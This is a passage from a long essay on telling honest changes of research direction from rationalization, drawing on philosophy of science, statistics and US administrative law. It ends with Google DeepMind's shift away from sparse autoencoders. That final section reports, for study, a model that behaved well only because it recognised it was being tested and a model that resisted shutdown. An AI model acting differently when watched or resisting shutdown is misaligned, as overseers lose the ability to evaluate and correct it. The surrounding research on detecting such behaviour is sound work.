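A useless programme would meet a threshold of "at least one" three times in four, though the leader who proposes it may think it realistic. A funder who began by thinking the programme was as likely to work as not would raise her estimate only to 57% after seeing it pass, compared with 89% if the threshold were three. A threshold of four would fail almost half of the good programmes. Collecting more evidence avoids this trade-off. With twelve trainees and a threshold of six, a useless programme passes 2% of the time and a good one 84%.

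Some conditions are almost impossible to fail, wherever the threshold is set. Meeting "We will publish two papers", for example, depends mainly on the group's persistence. Other conditions test the wrong thing. The detector passed as long as the group tested it on models the group had trained to lie. Google DeepMind's team similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a benchmark made of such admissions but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically.

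A funder can test the proposed condition by applying it to projects she already knows have failed. If most would have passed, the condition is too weak. She can also ask the project leader how likely he thinks he is to fail it. If he says 5%, either he knows something she should ask about or the condition is too easy to meet.

### Changes that predict something and changes that only explain

Suppose only one trainee has a job by June 2028, and the leader says that safety teams stopped hiring in 2027. This might be a fair explanation or an excuse. Scientists face the same problem when an experiment contradicts a theory, because they can nearly always keep the theory by changing some other assumption.

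The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect the core of a research programme. Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's theory for decades before Einstein explained it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory in the meantime, although it turned out to be wrong.

Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and scientists then find some of them, and degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate unfavourable results. In Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he illustrates this with beta decay, a form of radioactivity in which atomic nuclei emit electrons. The electrons carried varying amounts of energy, and some energy seemed to be missing. Niels Bohr was ready to believe that energy was conserved only on average.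 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried the missing energy.

Pauli's proposal looked like a bad excuse, since nobody had detected the particle and it had just the properties he needed. Paul Dirac was still making fun of it in 1936. But it implied that the electrons' energies must have a clear upper limit, which was an open question at the time. Experiments by a student named Henderson soon supported that limit.

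The same test applies to the leader's claim that a hiring freeze explains the missing jobs. If he adds that university laboratories are still hiring and that trainees who apply there will get posts at the usual rate, he has made a prediction that someone can check. If he uses the freeze only to explain the missing jobs, he has accounted for the bad result without predicting anything new.

Lakatos distinguished three ways a change to a theory can be "ad hoc", or made merely to fit, and each has a counterpart in a research project.

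| Fault in the change | Example from the detector group |
|---|---|
| It predicts nothing new | "The trainees have gained experience" |
| It predicts something new, which doesn't happen | "University laboratories will hire them", and none does |
| Its predictions come true, but no common idea connects one change with the next | A detector, then training, then a software package that turns out to be popular |

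He thought that good scientists wouldn't be satisfied with the patchwork in the last row. A funder has less reason to object, because a popular software package may do some good whatever the group set out to do. But she should notice that only the staff have stayed the same, and ask whether they are the best people to write software.

### Why hindsight is not enough

Lakatos admitted that nobody can reliably tell a progressive programme from a degenerating one at the time. He wrote that rationality works slowly and fallibly, and that people can call an experiment decisive only "with long hindsight". In 1933, for example, the physicist Lise Meitner gave up on saving the conservation of energy in beta decay, because every attempt needed a second process in the nucleus and nobody had found one. The programme to save conservation eventually won, but at that point it looked like the degenerating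 one by Lakatos's standard.

Enrico Fermi's 1933–34 theory of the neutrino contradicted the data then available on radium E, the element on which most of the research centred. Physicists understood only much later that radium E was a very unusual case, and came to regard the theory as remarkably accurate. If Fermi had promised in 1934 to abandon it unless it fitted the best available data, he would have abandoned a good theory. Lakatos doubted that the neutrino programme was progressive even between 1936 and 1950. Physicists first detected the neutrino in 1956.

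Paul Feyerabend objected in the same volume that nobody can use such a standard to decide when to stop. What looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer period of progress, so the standard has practical force only with a time limit. But Lakatos had argued that scientists shouldn't drop a theory at the first refutation because it deserves time to develop, and that argument applies equally well on the day the limit expires. As Feyerabend put it, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He concluded that the standard was empty without a time limit and, with one, open to the objection Lakatos had raised against earlier standards.

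Feyerabend's objection succeeds if the standard is supposed to show when a theory is beyond recovery. A funder only has to decide whether the next two years of money would do more good elsewhere, which is an easier question. She can stop paying for a line of work without claiming that it is mistaken. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones as the Earth moves round the Sun. Astronomers looked for this shift for nearly three centuries before telescopes were good enough to measure it in 1838. A patron in 1600 would have been right to stop paying for the search, even though the theory was correct that the Earth moves.

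This is why a failure condition should specify exactly what the project will stop doing. The detector's failure was a good reason to stop promising it to companies, but a much weaker reason to say that nobody could ever detect deception from a model's internals.

Lakatos was relaxed about who should stop. He wrote that brilliant scholars might push "any fantastic programme" ahead if a rich society paid for a few well-planned tests. The funder pays for those tests, so she can't be so relaxed. A talented group will usually find some confirmation of its route, and she has to ask what an equally talented group would have found by taking a better one.

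### When a group may change its condition

A condition that seemed sensible in 2026 may look foolish by 2028, so a rule against ever changing it would be a bad one. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, explains when scientists may justifiably depart from a registered plan. He thinks some departures make a test less severe, while others make it more severe or make the conclusion more valid, meaning better supported by what the researchers measured. His five reasons for departing concern plans for statistical analysis, but all five could arise for the condition on jobs.

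| Reason for departing | How it might arise | What the group might do |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | One trainee falls ill and can't look for work | Count the other five |
| Error in the plan | The date reads 2018 instead of 2028 | Correct it |
| Missing information | The condition doesn't say whether a six-month contract counts as a job | Let the judge decide before she sees who has one |
| Untested assumption that proves wrong | Safety teams turn out to hire only in September | Count in October |
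| False supporting hypothesis | Safety teams move many new staff to product work | Count only those who do safety work |

For each departure, Lakens would have the group ask how it affects the test's severity and the conclusion's validity. If a trainee falls ill, the group can reasonably count the other five, but it then has to choose a new threshold. If it still requires three jobs, a useless programme will pass 6% of the time, so the test becomes more severe. If it requires only two, a useless programme will pass 26% of the time. A sympathetic reader might well accept "two of five" as a fair adjustment to "three of six", although it more than doubles the chance that a useless programme passes.

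Mark Rubin, who defended undisclosed HARKing in some circumstances, doubts that a plan which allows such changes is much use for judging severity. In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2025), he considers a researcher who plans to compare two groups with Student's *t*-test, which assumes that the results vary equally in both groups. If they don't, the researcher will sensibly switch to Welch's test, which doesn't need the assumption. The real procedure then includes both tests, and it may include any number of others, since nobody can foresee every reason for a switch. With *k* independent tests, each with a probability *α* of wrongly finding an effect, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − (1 − *α*)ᵏ, which can't be calculated if *k* is unknown.

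Rubin shows that departures are common outside psychology too. He reports that 87% of trials of exercise for cancer patients had at least one, and that the share averaged about three-quarters across the five fields he looked at.

His formula describes someone who runs every test and counts any success, whereas the *t*-test researcher runs only one test on each set of data. Suppose there are two independent ways to measure the value of training, and a useless programme passes each of them 20% of the time. A useless programme will pass 36% of the time if the leader sees both results and picks one, but only 20% of the time if he has to pick before seeing either. The damage therefore depends on whether the person who changes the test knows which change would help.

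Unfortunately, the leader usually does know the result, and people look hardest for faults in a test they have just failed. Suppose half of the groups whose useless programmes fail find a respectable reason to run a second test. The share of useless programmes that pass will rise from 20% to 28%, even if every reason is true. The funder can limit this by giving the decision to someone who hasn't seen the results, and by asking whether the group would have wanted the change if it had passed. She can also allow only one further test, which keeps the rate at or below 36%. Rubin is right that nobody can calculate the exact rate, but an upper limit is often enough for a decision about a grant.

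### Does the plan matter at all?

Rubin also argues that Karl Popper's idea of severity doesn't depend on the plan. Popper compared how probable a result is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is on background knowledge alone. For three jobs out of six, on the invented figures, these probabilities are 82% and 10%, a ratio of about eight. For one job the ratio is about 1.3. Popper also wanted the result to have a probability well below a half on background knowledge, and the test to compare the hypothesis with a serious rival. Anyone can check all of this afterwards from public information, without knowing what the researcher intended.

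Popper asked scientists to lay down "criteria of refutation" beforehand, but Rubin points out that Popper treated such agreements as provisional and open to challenge at any time. Rubin also worries that a registered plan makes researchers reluctant to adopt a better test. For example, the leader might keep counting jobs on safety teams because he promised to, even after everyone had realized that the trainees were doing more good in government.

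Popper's measure can mislead a funder who doesn't know how many outcome measures a leader looked at. If he checked ten and reported the one that came out well, its ratio would be the same as if he had checked only that one. On Mayo's account, the search counts against him, because a method that looks in ten places will often find something by chance. In her August 2026 post, which doesn't mention Rubin, Mayo therefore rejects the idea that it makes no logical difference whether someone named a hypothesis before or after looking at the data. She also says plans serve a social purpose by letting other people check whether a researcher's decisions biased the test.

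Mayo thinks data can severely test a hypothesis even if the hypothesis was formed after seeing them. She once found a dent in her 1976 Camaro and went looking for a car whose tail fin matched it. The dent both suggested the hypothesis and tested it, but the test was severe because it was practically impossible for the dent to have that shape unless that type of fin had made it. Searching a database for a match to a criminal's DNA can be a severe test for the same reason.

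The DNA case depends on very low error rates, as Mayo says. If the chance of a false match is one in a million and the database holds a million innocent people, the chance of at least one false match is 63%. If the false-match rate is one in a billion, the chance falls to 0.1%.

A group can find a route late and still have evidence for it like the dent. Suppose the leader learns in 2028 that a company ran the group's software on every model before release, and the company's logs show that it held back two models as a result. Nobody predicted this, but the logs would be very unlikely to look that way if the software were useless.

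A leader who can choose when to count also has an advantage. Mayo objects to researchers collecting data until the result looks good because it makes a mistaken conclusion more likely, though some schools of statistics hold that it doesn't change what the data show. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time. Similarly, a leader with no fixed date can announce the count in whichever month it is highest.

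### Several routes, one project

Changing the route does more damage than changing the test for one route, because each new route brings a new test. Suppose the detector group moves from the detector to training, then to software, teaching materials and public outreach. Suppose also that the project is worthless by every route but passes an independent test of each one 20% of the time. It will then fail all five tests 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and pass at least one 67% of the time.

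| Routes tested | Chance that a worthless project passes at least one | Pass rate per test that holds the total at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 49% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 59% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 67% | 4.4% |

The right-hand column comes from solving 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ = 0.2 for *p*. If a group has five chances, each test must be one that a worthless project passes only 4.4% of the time. With six trainees, that means raising the threshold from three jobs to four, and almost half of the good programmes would then fail. A funder who allows many routes must therefore accept more worthless projects or reject more good ones, unless she can run larger tests.

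She usually won't know in advance how many routes a group will try, but she can halve the allowance each time. The test of the first route may pass a worthless project 10% of the time, the next 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. However many routes the group tries, the chance that a worthless project passes at least one test can't exceed 20%, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20. This holds even if the tests aren't independent. Tests of one project tend not to be, since the same weak staff may fail all of them, and in that case 67% is too high. If all five tests always had the same result, the figure would be 20%.

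One might reply that the detector's failure doesn't affect whether safety teams will hire trainees, so the training route shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. Rubin makes the statistical version of this point. If a researcher tests three hypotheses at the 5% level and draws a conclusion about one of them, the error rate for that conclusion is 5%, whatever happened to the others. It rises to 14% only if she draws a joint conclusion that any one of the three successes would support.

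By that reasoning, a funder who wants to know whether the training works can ignore the detector. But if she will renew the grant whenever the group shows that it is useful in some way, she is drawing the joint conclusion, and the calculation should include every route the group has tried, even those it dropped.

### Time limits on exploration

Some groups have no route yet and so can't write a condition of this kind. They can still agree when to stop. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published a procedure for research that starts from curiosity:

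1. Fix the length of the exploration before it starts. The team aims to see within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and to drop it if there are no signs of life.
2. During that time, follow whatever looks interesting, but stop at least every few days to ask what the main idea is.
3. At the end, preferably with someone from outside the project, try to show that the findings help with a proxy task, a measurable task that is meant to track progress toward the real goal. The researchers may choose the task after seeing what they found.
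4. If they can't find such a task, they may extend the exploration once, again for a fixed time.

The team adopted proxy tasks partly because it felt that it had learned little from its first six months of work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's activity into separate concepts. It thought that success on a good proxy task should change the researchers' minds about whether they were getting closer to their goal. Researchers can also ask whether failure would change their minds. If they would be just as confident after failing, the task can't help them decide when to stop.

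Allowing only one extension answers Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer, because a researcher who has agreed to that limit can't ask the question again every two weeks. The team doesn't claim that two weeks is the right length for every idea, and it lets researchers continue if they have new ideas or see progress, but it wants them to decide to continue instead of drifting.

Short time limits let a group try many directions. At four weeks each, the detector group could have explored nineteen in its eighteen months. But if a fifth of worthless directions show early promise by chance, about four would do so even if all nineteen were worthless. The limit reduces the time spent on ideas that go nowhere, but the group still has to test whatever survives on new evidence.

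Such a limit will also discard some good ideas. If a good direction has a 70% chance of showing progress in any two-week period, a group that stops after two periods without progress will drop 9% of its good directions. In a slower field, where the chance is 20%, it will drop 64%. Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the greatest breakthroughs, which is close to Richard Ngo's objection, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team still recommends limits because it thinks most researchers persist too long and too many already follow their curiosity. It also says some work, such as designing new kinds of neural network, needs longer periods.

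One exception it describes is an Anthropic team under Jack Lindsey, which likes to explore a puzzling behaviour freely until the team understands it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. Google DeepMind's team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful and thinks it is justified in relaxing the limits, but doubts that most researchers are in the same position.

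A funder in a slow field could base the time limit on how long successful projects there took to show their first result. If nine in ten did so within a year, a year is a reasonable limit. It may still be too short, because the record leaves out projects that people abandoned just before they would have worked.

The funder can also ask for an intermediate result. Physicists needed about a quarter of a century to detect Pauli's neutrino, but only a few years to find evidence for the upper limit on the electrons' energy, which his idea implied. A group working on the theory of agency might predict that its definition of a goal will correctly sort a set of simple programs written by an outsider, and name a date for the test. If the group can't name a result it expects within the next few years, the funder can still support it, but she should keep the grant small and make the group compete with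 new applicants when the money runs out.

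## Combining the answers and deciding what follows

A funder who applies the tests will often get mixed results. For example, the detector group might have a planning note from before the failure that already argued for training, but no failure condition. She has to combine these results into one judgement about honesty, then decide what to do about the grant.

How much a result counts depends on how much more often honest revisers produce it than rationalizers do. The rates in this section are invented. Say that 60% of honest revisers can show an early note arguing for the new route, compared with 30% of rationalizers. Such a note then counts 2 to 1 in favour of honesty. If 70% of honest revisers and 20% of rationalizers write a usable failure condition when asked, writing one counts 3.5 to 1.

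1. The funder starts with even odds, 1 to 1.
2. The early note multiplies the odds by 2, which makes them 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the group is honest.
3. The failure condition multiplies them by 3.5, which makes them 7 to 1, or 88%.

A missing result lowers the odds of an honest revision in the same way. For example, if 40% of honest revisers and 70% of rationalizers have no early note, the lack of one multiplies those odds by 4/7.

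| Early note | Failure condition | Odds that the group is honest | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| No | Yes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Yes | No | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| No | No | 3 to 14 | 18% |

The starting odds matter too. If the funder initially thinks that one group in five is honest, the two favourable results raise the chance that this group is honest to 64%. If she initially thinks four in five are, they raise it to 97%.

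Multiplying the ratios assumes that honest groups with an early note are no more likely than other honest groups to write a good condition, and that the same holds among rationalizers. That may be false, because both results could depend on whether the group has a good administrator, who files the planning notes and drafts the conditions. In that case, the note adds nothing once the funder has seen the condition, and the chance stays near 78%, the figure for the condition alone.

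The same problem arises when several results come from one document. A renewal application may name who will use the trainees, admit that the detector failed, and set a failure condition with a date. A funder who counts these as three separate signs of honesty may be mistaken, because one skilled writer could produce all three.

### What happens once groups know the tests

If the funder publishes guidance saying that renewal applications need a failure condition, groups will learn to write one. Colleagues will share successful applications, and a leader who has sincerely rationalized will copy the format without feeling dishonest. If 60% of rationalizers now write a usable condition, compared with 70% of honest revisers, the ratio falls from 3.5 to about 1.2. A condition alone then raises the chance that a revision is honest from 50% to only 54%. A condition and an early note together raise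 it to 70%, instead of 88%.

The funder should still ask for the condition, because someone will count the jobs in June 2028 no matter who drafted the text. But receiving a condition should reassure her less.

Some results are much harder to fake than others.

| Result | What a rationalizer would have to do to fake it |
|---|---|
| Good wording, such as naming a user or admitting the change | Copy a successful application |
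| A failure condition | Copy one, then accept the consequence if the route fails |
| An early mention of the route | Have listed many routes before the old one failed |
| Early spending on the route | Have paid for it before he needed it |
| Work that changed with the route | Give up some of the work he wanted to protect |

Old records are hard to fake if someone outside the group holds a copy. A rationalizer can fake a change in the work, but only by giving up some of what he is trying to protect. If the detector group's leader wants to keep running detector experiments, moving $300,000 of his $900,000 a year to teaching takes away a third of their funding. An honest leader who now believes in training loses much less by the same move, since he no longer expects much from the experiments. If the rationalizer makes the change anyway, the funder still gets the training she is paying for.

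One result that is hard to fake can therefore be stronger evidence than several that are easy to fake. If a revision starts with a 50% chance of being honest, passing five independent wording tests, each of which 70% of honest revisers and 60% of rationalizers pass, raises that chance to 68%. If 60% of honest revisers and 10% of rationalizers change their budget substantially, that one change raises the chance from 50% to 86%.

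### Where better rates could come from

Gregory Lewis and Imre Lakatos supported their tests with examples and general reasoning, but neither measured how often honest and rationalizing groups pass them. To measure this, a researcher would need projects whose authors' motives are known from independent evidence, such as private messages released in a lawsuit. People who hadn't seen that evidence would then apply the tests to the projects' public documents.

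Even a fairly large study would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 21 of 30 honest revisers and 6 of 30 rationalizers wrote a usable condition, the estimated ratio would be 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 7.4. The sample would also be unusual, because people whose messages end up in court are not typical researchers. A funder who has to guess the rates should treat 88% as "probably honest" and 67% as "perhaps honest". She should also check whether halving each ratio would change her decision.

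### Two ways of being wrong

The funder can mistake an honest reviser for a rationalizer, or she can miss a rationalization. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. As an example, we can apply the invented rates for the note and the condition to 100 groups, half of them honest.

| Whom the funder treats as rationalizing | Honest groups wrongly accused | Rationalizers missed |
|---|---|---|
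| Groups that lack both the note and the condition | 6 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Groups that lack either one | 29 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

A wrongly accused group may lose its grant, its staff and its reputation, and the funder loses a good project. Other groups that see people accused after admitting a change will admit fewer changes themselves. In an earlier example, 80% of honest groups and 50% of rationalizers reported a change of route. If fear cuts the honest rate to 50%, the funder gets 15 fewer reports from her 50 honest groups and can no longer use reports to tell honest groups from rationalizers. She will also learn later, or never, that 15 routes have failed.

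When the funder misses a rationalization, she mostly harms people she never meets. The detector group's renewal would cost $1.8 million. A taught programme that trains six people for $300,000 could train 36 for that money, and the other 30 won't know they missed a place. People who would have benefited from better safety research also lose out. None of these people can complain, whereas an accused group certainly will, so a funder who judges her record by the complaints she receives will become too lenient.

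She can compare the harm each error would do. If a wrong accusation does *F* units of harm and a missed rationalization does *M*, an accusation is worthwhile only when the chance of rationalization exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a wrong accusation is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%, and of the four combinations of results, only the one with no early note and no failure condition exceeds it, at 82%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and a group with an early note but no failure condition also exceeds it, at 57%.

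### The judge's own bias

The funder has motives too. If she approved the 2024 application, she may want to believe the money did some good, and the training route lets her believe it. A reviewer who competes with the group for grants has the opposite motive. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that people use the charge of rationalization as an excuse to ignore others, and their warning applies especially to him.

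A biased judge can get the verdict he wants without misreading any document, either by choosing pessimistic starting odds or by deciding which tests matter after he has read the application. If an honest group fails each of five independent tests 30% of the time, it will fail at least one of them 83% of the time. A hostile reviewer who can choose which test to count will usually have a failure to report, much as a leader with nineteen possible routes will usually have one that looks good.

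Similar precautions work against both. Before opening the application, the reviewer can write down the starting odds, the tests he will use, and roughly how much each result will count. Someone else can copy out the dated records without the group's name, although in a small field he may still recognize the work. He can also apply the same tests to a group he admires, or to one that kept its original route despite bad results. If he excuses in one group what he condemns in another, he is judging them inconsistently.

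### From verdict to action

The funder has three questions to answer, but most of her possible actions depend on whether the route is sound and how much the work costs. She can therefore make most decisions without settling what the leader was thinking.

| Is the account truthful? | Is the new route sound? | Should the work go on? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, as planned | Accept the change |
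| No, or it omits the change | Yes | Yes, as planned | Correct the record, then continue |
| Either | Yes, but the group wants money for a further stage | Only if it beats other projects at full cost | Reapply as a new project |
| Either | Yes, but it wouldn't have justified the whole project | Only the little that remains | Finish and stop |
| Either | No | No | Stop now |

If the account is untruthful in any of the last three rows, the group should also correct the record, since other people may rely on it. The funder can ask for a correction without making an accusation, and she can ask even if she thinks the omission was only careless. An honest group can make the correction in an afternoon.

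The detector group would get three of these instructions. It should correct the record, finish and stop the work under the first grant, and reapply for the $1.8 million with a plan designed for training.

The leader's honesty matters most when the application contains claims that nobody outside the group can check, such as "The trainees are becoming excellent researchers." At 88%, the funder might accept his word. At 18%, she could pay an outside researcher to interview the trainees, or make a smaller grant for a shorter period, neither of which would do an honest group much harm.

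### A similar rule in American administrative law

United States courts have a rule for government agencies that change their reasons, which goes back to the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Commission, which regulates the securities markets, was reviewing plans to reorganize a utility holding company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud, but it approved the plan only on the condition that the managers give up these shares for the price they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying principles that courts already applied to people in positions of trust.

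The Court found that courts had no such rule against managers buying shares. The Commission then defended its order by citing its special experience with reorganizations. The Court agreed that the Commission could act on that experience, but the Commission hadn't done so when it made the order, and the Court would judge the order only on the grounds the Commission had used. It sent the case back. The Commission ruled against the managers again, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld that decision, reversing a lower court that had overturned it.

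In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of Univ. of Cal* (2020), the Supreme Court set out what an agency may do when its first explanation is inadequate. The case concerned DACA, a programme under which about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children could stay and work. In September 2017, Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended it, saying it was unlawful. After several courts found fault with her explanation, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum in June 2018 that left Duke's decision in place but added new reasons, including that Congress should decide such matters and that the government should send a message about enforcing immigration law.

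By five votes to four, the Court refused to consider the new reasons. It held that an agency in this position has two options:

- It can explain more fully the reasons it had when it acted, without adding new ones.
- It can make a new decision, for any reasons it likes, if it follows the procedure for new decisions.

Nielsen had done neither, because she defended the old decision with new reasons. The Court thought that allowing this would force challengers to respond to reasons that kept changing, and would weaken confidence that the stated reasons were more than convenient positions for a lawsuit. In dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that the rule excludes only explanations invented by an agency's lawyers, and Nielsen was the official in charge. The majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Kavanaugh also expected the ruling to achieve little except delay,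 since the department could relabel her memorandum as a new decision.

The Supreme Court's *Biden v. Texas* (2022) is an example of the second option. In June 2021, the government ended a programme that sent some migrants back to Mexico to wait for their hearings, and a court found the government's explanation inadequate. That October, the Secretary ended the programme again, with a 39-page explanation. It discussed what he called the strongest argument for keeping the programme, that far fewer people had crossed the border after it began. The Court held that he could not be accused of after-the-fact rationalization, because he had made a new decision.

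The detector group's renewal application resembles Nielsen's memorandum because it gives the old project a new justification. Under the agencies' rule, the leader could explain more fully why he had expected the detector to work in 2024. He could also submit a new project based on training, but he would have to say that he had changed course. He couldn't claim that training had justified the 2024 grant. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L. L. C.* (2025), a case about e-cigarettes, the Supreme Court repeated that agencies may change their policies if they show that they know they are doing so, give good reasons, and consider people who have seriously relied on the old policy. For the detector group, those people might include companies that had planned to use the detector.

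### Where the comparison with research breaks down

A court is not supposed to replace an agency's policy judgement with its own, so it can't supply a judgement the agency hasn't made. But a funder's job is to decide which work deserves money, so she may fund a project for a good reason that its leader missed.

The funder's position is closer to that of an appeal court reviewing a lower court. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court noted that appeal courts uphold a correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back would be wasteful. According to *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, a *Yale Law Journal* article, courts also regularly uphold laws on grounds that Congress didn't state. If she has already read the hiring agreements for the next four trainees, she may gain nothing from making the group apply again.

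The rule also serves political accountability, a purpose that research lacks. The law professor Benjamin Eidelson, in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021), reads the DACA decision as an attempt to make the administration face the political consequences of its choice. The government had said that the law left it no option. On his reading, if it wanted to end the programme as a matter of policy, it had to say so openly so that voters could respond. Eidelson was co-counsel for some of the parties who won the case, so he had reason to like the ruling, but the opinion does say that the public must be able to respond to an agency's reasons. Research groups have no voters, and their reasons matter to a few funders and colleagues, who can usually ask for more detail.

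A court also reviews a single past decision by an agency to end a programme, whereas a research group decides every month whether to carry on, and its reasons should change as it learns. A strict ban on new reasons would keep the detector group committed to a detector that doesn't work. The ban makes sense only for claims about the past, such as "We were right to start this project."

The rule also doesn't detect insincerity. An official who decided long ago can go through the procedure again and reach the same result, as Kavanaugh expected. Courts do sometimes reject a reason as a pretext. According to Eidelson, the Supreme Court did so in 2019, when the government tried to add a citizenship question to the census. But courts don't usually question the motives behind a properly made new decision. Justice Hugo Black raised a similar objection in his *Chenery* dissent, arguing that the Court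 could make the Commission use more words, but that more words would hardly make its purpose any clearer. For a funder, this means that a new application is another signal of honesty that an insincere group can easily send. It is useful because it makes the group state the full cost and compete with other projects.

A small change may also not be worth the time it takes to reapply. Courts face a similar problem when an agency's decision contains a minor error. In the e-cigarette case, the Supreme Court said that sending a decision back may be pointless if many findings support it and only one is unsound. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) concludes that it remains unclear when courts may excuse an agency's error as harmless. A funder can set her own threshold in advance. She might require a new application if the group has dropped the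 route that justified most of its budget, and accept a corrected paragraph in the annual report if it has dropped a minor one.

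## The tests applied: interpretability research at Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, publicly revised its theory of change. In 2024 it hoped to make AI safer by working out nearly everything that happens inside a neural network. By the end of 2025 it had replaced that aim with several narrower ones and explained why. The team published reports and results along the way, so an outsider can apply the same tests to it as to the invented detector group.

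### The old route

The Google DeepMind team's old aim was a near-complete account of a model's computations, like a program's source code reconstructed from the finished software. Such an account would have let people look for deception and, if they found none, be confident that there was none. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, the team admitted that its main focus in practice had been "general deep understanding", which it hoped would eventually help with safety. That was a thin theory of change, because it left out who would use the understanding and how.

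The team's main tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). At each processing step, a language model holds a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "latents" out of many thousands. The hope is that each latent stands for one concept a person can recognize.

In its first public progress update, from 2024, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing "further basic science" on them. The team judged an SAE by how accurately it could rebuild the original numbers from a few latents. Its newer designs scored better, but the team didn't know how much this mattered because it couldn't tell how much error an SAE could make and still be useful. "I honestly don't think I learned that much in the first half of 2024," Nanda said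 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the December post.

### A practical task and a simple rival

The team then asked what SAEs could do that simpler methods couldn't. It chose the task of detecting harmful intent, meaning whether a chatbot user wants help with something harmful. Some requests included a jailbreak, text meant to make a model ignore its safety training.

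The rival method, a linear probe, multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and flags any prompt with a high total. The team expected a detector built from a few SAE latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it could use only a few clean concepts, while a linear probe might also learn accidental features of the training examples.

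Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the outcome in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). Using Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, they trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, some with jailbreaks absent from the training prompts. The linear probe's scores in the table give the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

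| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Poor, even on the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower than on the original numbers | 0.048 lower |

The last row suggests that the SAE discarded information the detector needed for unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite.

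Smith and colleagues tried hard to make the SAEs work. They suspected that the SAEs had seen too little conversation in training, so they trained some further on chats, which closed about half the gap. The SAEs also helped the team find misleading clues in the data. One latent separated the two kinds of prompt well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such clues, which kept the linear probe from learning them too. As the team pointed out, this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

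They wrote that they wouldn't have changed direction for this result alone, but similar ones were accumulating. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of SAEs. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan were among the five authors. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called their findings "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. They wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", so it discouraged them that promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a strong alternative.

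Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where they beat the alternatives. They cut back on basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool. They named three subjects to explore instead: differences between two versions of a model, models trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

### The new routes

By December 2025 the team had turned this into a general approach. The team starts with a problem it thinks matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It then finds a proxy task and tries the simplest methods first.

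Its main example came from another company. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become good at noticing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed the difference between the model's internal states on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. When they subtracted this difference as the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

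Google DeepMind's companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, appeared on the same day and sets out the new routes. The table shows the three main ones.

| Route | Who would use the result, and for what | Earlier record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science of misalignment | Developers, to tell whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused | Resembles "auditing for deception", ranked second in Nanda's 2022 list | Google DeepMind's study of a model that resisted shutdown |
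| Helping other safety work | Teams that test or train models, to fix weak points in their methods | Resembles "speeding up other alignment research", ranked first | Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 |
| Monitoring | Companies, to catch dangerous actions cheaply as a model runs | 2025 report on SAEs | Probes for Gemini, Google's main model |

The team also hopes to use a model's internals to influence its training. It concedes that better training data is an extremely strong competitor.

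### Did the team report the change?

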